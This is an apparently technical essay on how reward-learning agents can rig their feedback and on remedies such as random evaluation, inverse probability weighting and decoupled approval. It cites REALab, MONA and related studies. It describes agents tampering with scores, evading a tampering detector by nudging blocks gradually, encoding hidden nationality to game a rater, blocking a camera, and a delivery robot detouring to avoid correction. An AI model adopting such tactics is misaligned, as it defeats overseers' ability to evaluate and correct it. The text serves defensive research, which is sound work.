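To test this, the researchers put the child's problem into a grid world. Money lies one square north of the agent and is worth 10 under R_B, while a stethoscope one square south is worth 1 under R_D. The father is one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. The agent loses 0.1 each turn. If it has asked neither parent, its reward is the average of the two functions. The researchers trained a standard agent and a counterfactual agent with Q-learning, repeating each set-up 1,000 times. The counterfactual agent's default policy was to walk to the mother, so they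 treated her answer as correct when they scored both agents. The table gives the value of the policies the agents learned.

| What the agent believes beforehand | Standard agent, by its own reckoning | Standard agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
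| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent already knows what its mother will say, but her answer counts only once the agent hears it. The agent therefore takes five turns to get the answer and then the money, when it could get the money in one. Going straight to the money would score 0.4 more under either reward function, so asking first is a certain loss.

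In the second row, the standard agent never asks. If it doesn't ask, the money still counts for half of 10, whereas asking would leave it with a stethoscope worth 1. The household robot also skips the query when it spills water, but it does so to avoid a low score rather than a change of goal. In the third row, the standard agent asks its father because he is nearer, and his answer conflicts with the mother's half the time.

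The experiment is a clear illustration, but the third row depends on the researchers' decision to treat the mother as right. If they had used the father's answer as the standard, the counterfactual agent would have been the one pursuing the wrong career half the time. The method keeps the agent from influencing its goal, but the designer must still pick a default policy under which people would give good answers. The agent must also predict those answers, and it may ignore a correction that someone actually makes if nobody would have made it under the default policy.

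### Why a correct learner gains nothing from a favourable question

These results bear directly on an agent that chooses its queries. Suppose the reward function R is a fixed fact and the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, weighing each answer o by how likely it was, given the question q. Then

Σ_o P(o | q) E[R | o, q] = E[R]

The left side is the estimate the agent expects to have after asking, and the right side is its current estimate. The question doesn't appear on the right, so the agent can't expect any question to raise or lower its estimate. If good news is likely, the current estimate already accounts for it, and the rare bad news would lower the estimate by more than the good news would raise it. A learner that records unseen rewards as 0 breaks this rule, because it can replace a −10 with a 0 by not asking about a spill.

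A question can still raise the agent's expected return by helping it choose better. Suppose the household robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want the kitchen cleaned quickly or thoroughly. A quick clean is worth 10 to an owner who wants speed, a thorough clean is worth 1 to an owner who wants thoroughness, and the wrong kind of clean is worth 0. The robot can ask a plain question, which gets an honest answer, or the leading question "Quick is fine, isn't it?" An owner who wants speed always says yes to the leading question, and an owner who wants thoroughness says yes 80% of the time.

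The owner therefore says yes to the leading question with probability 0.9. A robot that accounts for the leading wording raises its probability of speed from 0.5 to 0.56 after a yes and lowers it to 0 after a no. Its average probability is still 0.5 (0.9 × 0.56 + 0.1 × 0). A robot that takes answers at face value moves to 1 after a yes and 0 after a no, so its average rises to 0.9.

| Question | Expected return, correct robot | Expected return, face-value robot's own reckoning | True return, face-value robot |
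|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Plain | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Leading | 5.1 | 9.1 | 5.1 |

The correct robot asks the plain question if c is below 0.5. The face-value robot asks the leading one and misses most of the information it could have had. In this example, both robots act identically after hearing an answer, so the whole loss comes from the choice of question.

### How the assumptions can fail

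The face-value robot is learning about a fixed reward function, but its model of how answers arise is wrong. Shah argues in the Alignment Newsletter that an imperfect update rule is enough for rigging. In his example, Alice prefers apples to bananas, and a robot infers that she likes whichever fruit she eats. Apples are easier for the robot to grasp, so it learns to throw the bananas away. Alice then eats an apple, and the robot concludes that she likes apples. This is true, but the robot would have concluded it whatever she liked. Shah argues that the robot learns to exploit its update rule because training improves its actions but not the rule.

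A model that is adequate at first can also become inadequate when the agent gains new abilities. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a forum bot that earns reward for admitting users who know a password. The bot can't rig the process if it can only check passwords or ask for them, but if it can send any message, it can tell users the password while asking them to enter it. *REALab* (2020), a study of agents that tamper with their feedback, argues that in the real world agents will be able to influence every feedback mechanism. Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any process that people can modify while it runs to be riggable, which is a problem because designers often want to keep the ability to correct an agent's goal. Decoupled queries, which ask about an action sampled independently of the one the agent takes, are a partial remedy.

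The argument also assumes that there is a fixed reward function to find. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study cases where people's preferences change and the agent can influence the change. In one hypothetical case, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user named Bob. By his original preferences this is worth −100, but it turns him into a believer, who values each later showing at +100. A system that maximises reward as Bob judges it at each step will convert him if it has more than two steps. Judging everything by his initial preferences avoids this, but if he starts as a believer, the system will work to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences count. Each either allowed undesirable influence or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable policy.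 No update rule can solve this problem, because the difficulty is in deciding what the agent should learn.

Even with a fixed reward function and a sound model, the learner may not update correctly, because exact updating is rarely possible in large problems and approximations can be exploited. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) tested whether changes in language models' beliefs could be predicted from their initial beliefs, which should be impossible for a correct learner. They had another model rate how strongly each of six models believed a claim as it reasoned, then measured the slope of the change in belief against the initial belief. The slope was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups with step-by-step reasoning, so beliefs tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. On contested opinions from an online debating forum, the average slope was about 0.10,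 so at each step of reasoning, belief in a claim that began at 0.8 would gain about 0.06 more than belief in one that began at 0.2.

The test used models from 2024 and 2025 and covered forecasts, opinions and paper reviews rather than rewards. Some of the drift could also have occurred because the models were underconfident at first, although steeper slopes were associated with less accurate forecasts. The results give reason to doubt that a language model's estimate of its own goal would stay the same on average, but they don't show that any model chooses questions to change that estimate.

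The agent must also plan with the reward function it will have after hearing the answer. The commenter with the heroin example suggested that the agent should choose each action by its current estimate and update afterwards. This removes the incentive to steer the update, but a page on Arbital, an explanatory website, shows how it can go wrong. A delivery robot is 60% sure that a parcel should go to the user's home and 40% sure that it should go to the office. The right address is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. One route passes the restaurant where the user is having lunch, and the user could correct the robot there.

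Meeting the user raises the robot's chance of a correct delivery from 60% to 100%. But if the robot plans with the most likely reward function, it values a home delivery at 1 and expects only 0.6 if it meets the user, because there is a 40% chance of being sent to the office. It will therefore accept a detour that lowers its reward by up to 0.4 to avoid being corrected. The page presents two remedies as workable. The robot could learn how people want it to behave as well as where they want parcels delivered, since the user would object to being avoided. Alternatively, it could treat what the user wants like any other unknown fact and count future answers as evidence too, which would give it a reason to walk past the restaurant. According to the page, this second idea is more intuitive but harder to apply when the robot can't calculate the exact probabilities.

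Finally, a fixed reward function may reward manipulation. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* gives the example of an agent whose reward function is certain from the start and measures how much its teacher smiles. Nothing the agent does can change that function, so the learning process is unriggable. But the agent could still drug the teacher to make them smile more.

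## Taking the choice of query away from the choice of action

An agent can steer evaluation towards its good work only if it can influence what people evaluate. A designer can remove that influence by choosing the queries at random, or can let the agent choose them and then adjust the records to correct for its choices. Decoupled approval goes further by having people evaluate an action that the agent may not have taken.

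### Evaluating episodes at random

Under random evaluation, a supervisor evaluates each episode with the same probability p, whatever the agent did in it. Whether an episode is evaluated is then unrelated to its reward, so the covariance in the earlier bias formula is zero and the average observed reward differs from the true average only by chance.

The agent must not be able to predict which episodes will be drawn for evaluation. If a camera light comes on before each evening that the supervisor will evaluate, the household robot can learn to work carefully only when the light is on, and training never corrects what it does at other times. The designer can instead make the draw after the episode, but then needs a recording, because spilled water may have dried by the time anyone looks. The robot must also be unable to interfere with the evaluation. If it can knock over the camera on a bad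 evening, bad evenings will be missing from the records even though the draw was fair.

Random evaluation also tends to miss rare failures. Suppose the robot spills water in 10 of 1,000 episodes and the supervisor evaluates 5% of the episodes. The probability that the supervisor sees none of the ten spills is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the supervisor would have to evaluate about 26% of the episodes.

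### What random labels cost

In the earlier maze and running tasks, random selection needed roughly 10 to 19 times as many labels as the SURE method. Random evaluation also continues after the agent has nothing left to learn. With p = 0.1 and c = 0.5, the total query cost over 10,000 episodes is about 500, even if the agent learned everything in the first hundred. The designer can lower p over time, but the schedule should not depend on the agent's scores, because the agent could then gain by doing well early in order to be evaluated less often later.

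The evidence on language models is mixed. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to seven billion parameters on pairs of their own answers, with another model judging which answer in each pair was better. Choosing pairs by uncertainty gave no consistent gain over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. Choosing by uncertainty did help a fragile model, Gemma-2B, during training for harmlessness. With one of the judges, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by about 10 percentage points on average when pairs were random, because some runs collapsed, but barely changed when pairs were chosen.

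Labels from a model are easy to get, so saving them matters little in these experiments. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) reports that when people can label only a few pairs, random pairs are often redundant and adaptive choices work better. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) also reports that choosing pairs well consistently improves on existing methods.

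### Dividing by the probability of a query

A designer who wants the savings from chosen queries can correct for the choice. Let pᵢ be the probability of a query in episode i, and let qᵢ be 1 if the query happened and 0 if not. The corrected estimate of the average reward over n episodes is

(1/n) Σ qᵢ rᵢ / pᵢ

In the earlier example, the agent queried 90% of 60 good episodes and 10% of 40 bad ones, and the rewards it saw averaged 0.86. Dividing each of these rewards by its query probability and summing gives 54/0.9 − 4/0.1 = 60 − 40 = 20. The mean over all 100 episodes is therefore 0.20, which is the true mean. The correction works because qᵢ/pᵢ averages 1, so each episode is expected to count once, however rarely the agent queries it.

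This method, inverse probability weighting, goes back to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) applies it to labels that a sampling rule selects.

### Why small probabilities make the estimate noisy

Each bad episode in the example's records stands for ten. If the records had happened to contain five bad episodes instead of four, the estimate would have dropped from 0.20 to 0.10. If the agent queried only 1% of the bad episodes, the records would contain none of them about two times in three, and the estimate would be around 0.60. With a single bad episode in the records, it would be around −0.40. The estimates would still average 0.20 over many repetitions, but each one would be too far from that average to be much use.

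If the agent makes each query independently, the standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is

(1/n) √[ Σ rᵢ² (1/pᵢ − 1) ]

The table compares three ways of allocating an average of 58 queries across the same 100 episodes. The mixed rule averages the agent's own query probability with a uniform 58%.

| Who picks the queries | Good episodes queried | Bad episodes queried | Standard error |
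|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 90% | 10% | 0.191 |
| Half agent, half random | 74% | 34% | 0.099 |
| Random | 58% | 58% | 0.085 |

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, recommend such a mixture because it keeps every probability above zero. They also reduce the noise by using a model's predictions. If fᵢ is the predicted reward of episode i, their estimate is

(1/n) Σ [ fᵢ + (rᵢ − fᵢ) qᵢ / pᵢ ]

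The weights now multiply only the model's errors. If a reward model predicts 0.8 for every good episode and −0.8 for every bad one, each error is a fifth as large as the reward, and the standard error for the agent's own queries falls from 0.191 to 0.038. Bad predictions make the estimate noisier but don't bias it.

The best query probabilities for this estimate are proportional to the expected size of the model's error. A designer who wants an accurate average should therefore query where the model is unreliable, even if the rewards there are low. In tests on survey, census and protein data, Zrnic and Candès found that their method could need over 80% fewer labels than a classical estimate. The classical estimate used labels for randomly chosen data points and no predictive model, so part of the reduction came from the predictions.

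Choosing by uncertainty can also make results worse. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, estimated a presidential candidate's approval rate with a model they had deliberately trained on little data. The model's estimates of its own errors were inaccurate, so some people whose answers it predicted badly were very unlikely to be sampled, and the approval estimate was noisier than if people had been sampled uniformly at random. The paper's method estimates how far to move the chosen probabilities towards uniform ones, and with enough data it does at least as well as using either set of probabilities alone.

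These probabilities may change as labels come in. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) proves that a related estimate stays unbiased at every sample size when an algorithm chooses which labels to collect, one after another.

### Zero and unknown probabilities

If the agent never queries a bad episode, the corrected estimate is 54/0.9/100 = 0.60, whether a bad episode is worth −1 or −100. No weight can correct for episodes that never appear in the records. This problem arises in practice because a trained agent often becomes deterministic, always querying in some situations and never in others.

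Unknown probabilities are just as damaging. A designer who knows only that the agent queried 58 of 100 episodes would divide every observed reward by 0.58 and get 50/0.58/100 = 0.86, the original biased average. If the agent's program uses a random draw to decide whether to query, the designer can record the probability at the time. But nobody has such a record when an owner's mood or a faulty sensor determines which rewards are visible.

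In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, Wei, Qu and Miao (2026) studied rewards whose visibility depends on their size. Their method infers a hidden reward from what happens next. The robot with the full bucket, for example, earns +2 on four trips out of five and −10 on the fifth, when it spills. Suppose the sensor now hides most spills but not all. From the trips with visible rewards, the designer learns that the floor looks wet after 90% of spills and 10% of clean trips.

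The method then fills in each hidden reward with −11.5 if the floor looks wet and 3.5 if it looks dry. Neither number is a real reward, but they have the right averages:

- after a spill, 0.9 × (−11.5) + 0.1 × 3.5 = −10
- after a clean trip, 0.1 × (−11.5) + 0.9 × 3.5 = 2

The method therefore recovers the full bucket's true average reward of −0.4, even though nobody knows how often the sensor hides a spill. The method fails if the sensor hides every spill, because the designer then never learns what usually follows one. It also assumes that the state of the floor does not directly affect whether the sensor shows the reward.

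In simulations with 20% to 80% of rewards missing, the new method's error kept shrinking as the amount of data grew. Ignoring the missing rewards left an error that more data did not remove, and so did a version of inverse probability weighting. The new method also had the lowest bias on hospital records of 13,943 patients with sepsis, but the researchers had hidden those rewards themselves, using a rule that depended on the reward. Both tests measured how well the method evaluates a given policy, and neither involved training an agent that could react to the method.

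### Reweighting does not fix the incentive by itself

Accurate records do not guarantee that training leaves the choice of query alone. Suppose a policy-gradient method records R/p for an episode that the agent queried with probability p, and 0 for an episode without a query. Leave the query cost aside. With z as the parameter that sets p, as in the earlier derivation, the average change in z is proportional to

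p × (R/p) × (1 − p) = (1 − p) R

The agent thus learns to query more where rewards are positive and less where they are negative, although it gains nothing by doing so, because the recorded reward averages R at every value of p. The update is wrong because it treats the weight 1/p as fixed, when the weight falls as p rises. Including that fall adds −(1 − p)R to the change, which cancels the error exactly.

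A simpler solution is to train only the ordinary actions on the reweighted rewards and set the query probabilities by a separate rule, such as one based on the reward model's uncertainty. The average update for the ordinary actions is then the same as if the agent had seen every reward.

### Acting on one choice and asking about another

Reweighting also assumes that the scores are genuine. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that can alter their scores, for instance by pressing a button that adds points. The agents' feedback is approval, a supervisor's rating of how good it would be to take a given action in the current state, including its long-term consequences. Because the rating already includes those consequences, the agent only has to maximise the next rating.

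At each step, the policy-gradient version of decoupled approval works as follows:

1. In state s, the agent draws an action a from its policy π.
2. It draws a query k from the same policy, independently of a.
3. It takes action a, while the supervisor rates k.
4. It receives the rating d, which action a may have altered.
5. It changes its policy parameters θ by α d ∇ log π(k | s), which makes k more likely if d is high.

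Ordinary approval learning is the same except that k is always equal to a.

Suppose the robot can wash a plate, which the supervisor rates 1, or press a button, which the supervisor rates 0. Pressing the button adds 10 to the next rating the robot receives.

| Action taken | Rating received for washing | Rating received for pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Wash | 1 | 0 |
| Press | 11 | 10 |

An ordinary learner sees only the rating of the action it takes, which is 1 for washing and 10 for pressing, so it learns to press. A decoupled learner sees all four ratings. If it presses half the time, the ratings average 6 for queries about washing and 5 for queries about pressing, so it learns to wash.

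The general proof is short. Write the received rating as δ(s, k) + C, where δ is the true rating and C is an offset that may depend on the action taken but not on the query. The average update is proportional to

E[ (δ(s, k) + C) ∇ log π(k | s) ]

Since a and k are independent, the part with C separates into E[C] × E[∇ log π(k | s)]. The second factor is the sum over all k of π(k | s) ∇ log π(k | s), which equals the sum of ∇π(k | s). The probabilities add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0. The offset therefore drops out however large it is, and the average update is the same as with the true ratings.

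The same independence removes the incentive to avoid evaluation, a case Uesato and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose some actions drive the owner out of the room, so that no rating arrives and the learner skips the update. An ordinary learner then never gets a low rating for those actions. A decoupled learner gets fewer ratings overall, but which ratings it loses does not depend on k, so learning slows down while its average direction stays the same.

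### Why the Q-learning version needs a correction

Decoupled Q-learning also draws a and k independently at each step, but that is not enough because both depend on the current Q-values, which change during training. When the robot prefers the button, it presses often and also asks about pressing often, so most queries about pressing coincide with the extra 10 points.

Suppose the robot picks its preferred option 90% of the time, both for acting and for asking. While it prefers pressing, the average offset is 9. The entry for pressing moves quickly towards 9, and the entry for washing moves slowly towards 10 because the robot seldom asks about washing. Once washing overtakes pressing, the robot mostly washes and the average offset drops to 1. The entry for washing then gets most of the updates and falls quickly towards 2, while the entry for pressing falls slowly towards 1. Washing soon drops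 below pressing again, so the robot spends most of its time preferring the button.

The correction divides the learning rate by the probability of the query, the same weight as in inverse probability weighting. Rare queries then cause larger changes, so both entries move at the same average speed. Uesato and colleagues ran each method 100 times on this two-action problem with random starting values. The corrected method preferred the right action on more than 80% of steps in 98 runs. The uncorrected method did so in 15 runs, and ordinary approval learning did so in none.

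### Tests in a simulated world

The main experiments used REALab, a three-dimensional simulation that stores feedback as the distance between two blocks. The agent can change its own scores by pushing the blocks. In the Unlock Door task, small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple behind a door is worth 10 and ends the episode. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the received feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

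| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled Q-learning, no correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on true rewards directly | 6% | 14.8 |

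The last agent had no reason to touch the blocks, so its 6% is a rough estimate of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Most of the improvement over standard learning came from using approval and maximising only the next rating. Such an agent tampers when it happens to pass the blocks, but doesn't make a detour to reach them. Decoupling then removed about half or more of the remaining tampering.

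The detector penalised suspected tampering and ended the episode. It worked well on an agent that had trained without it, but an agent trained against it learned to nudge both blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

These figures are averages of only two training runs per agent, and the supervisor was a neural network trained on the true rewards. In a second task, Seek-Avoid, this simulated supervisor had learned to disapprove of tampering, and all the approval agents tampered in 1% to 3% of episodes, with or without decoupling. Decoupling made a clearer difference in 1,000 small random worlds, where the decoupled policy gradient reached at least 80% of the supervisor's return in every world and the ordinary version did so in 35% of them. *REALab* also acknowledges that its blocks are less closely tied to the task than human feedback is in real life, which makes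 tampering less likely.

### When tampering favours particular answers

The proof requires the offset to be the same for every query. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings, and the main exception they name is a self-aggrandising action, which raises its own ratings. A robot that persuades its owner that spills are harmless changes the owner's answers about spills but not about plates. Decoupling is therefore only a partial remedy for riggable learning.

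Suppose the button adds 10 only to ratings of pressing the button. If the robot presses with probability x, queries about pressing return an average rating of 10x, and queries about washing return an average of 1. Training then favours pressing once x exceeds 0.1, so an agent learns to wash if it starts below that level and to press if it starts above it. This fits what the researchers suspected but did not prove, that decoupling can still work when self-aggrandising actions are rare enough. The REALab results support this somewhat, because the assumption does not strictly hold there either.

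### Rating actions that nobody took

The supervisor must also rate proposed actions accurately. This is harder than judging finished work, because the supervisor has to imagine what would follow.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a related use of approval, in which agents also maximise only the next rating but the supervisor rates the action actually taken. The experiments therefore test approval without the independent query. In one task, a language model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that using nationality would raise the score. The model learned to hide the nationality in the rewritten text when trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but not when trained with MONA.

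In a further test, a frozen copy of the model finished the task, and the result served as the approval rating for the summary. Farquhar and colleagues describe this as conceptually related to decoupled approval. The model learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone, and the rating rewarded this because the frozen copy's decisions followed the tone. Decoupled queries could have the same problem, because simulating an action is a tempting way to rate one that nobody took. Farquhar and colleagues recommend that supervisors predict how useful an action will be without observing its results. An agent trained this way won't learn good strategies whose value its supervisor fails to foresee.

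The approval ratings may not need to be very accurate. In a small grid world, an agent earned a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected this. Agents that planned far ahead blocked the camera with one box and scored twice, while agents that maximised only the next reward plus approval did not. Adding noise to the approval made good behaviour less consistent. Even with a lot of noise, there was a planning horizon long enough for the agent to do the task but too short for it to block the camera.

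### Choosing and combining remedies

| Remedy | What it requires | Main cost | Failure it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random evaluation | A draw that the agent can't foresee or spoil | Many uninformative labels, and rare failures go unseen | Asking mostly about good work |
| Reweighting | The probability of each query, never zero | Noise when probabilities are small | Biased averages from chosen queries |
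| Inferring rewards from the next state | Some visible rewards of every size, and later states that reflect them | More data and stronger assumptions | Bias when rewards are hidden by size |
| Decoupled approval | Tampering that affects all queries equally | Ratings of actions that nobody took | Gaining by altering or escaping feedback |

Decoupled approval as tested needs far more ratings than human supervisors could give, since each agent trained for roughly 100 million steps with a rating at every step. Random evaluation can reduce this workload. If a person rates a random 1% of the queries and the learner skips the rest, the average update keeps its direction and shrinks to a hundredth of its size, so learning needs more steps but far fewer ratings per step.

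If the agent cannot tamper with its scores, mixing chosen and random queries takes less evaluation effort. For example, the designer could evaluate a random 5% of the household robot's episodes, add queries where the reward model's predictions are most uncertain, and record each episode's probability of being evaluated. Since that probability would be at least 5%, no reward would have an inverse-probability weight above 20. The robot could still influence which of its other episodes the owner sees by steering towards situations where the predictions are uncertain, but the random 5% would also cover its ordinary evenings.
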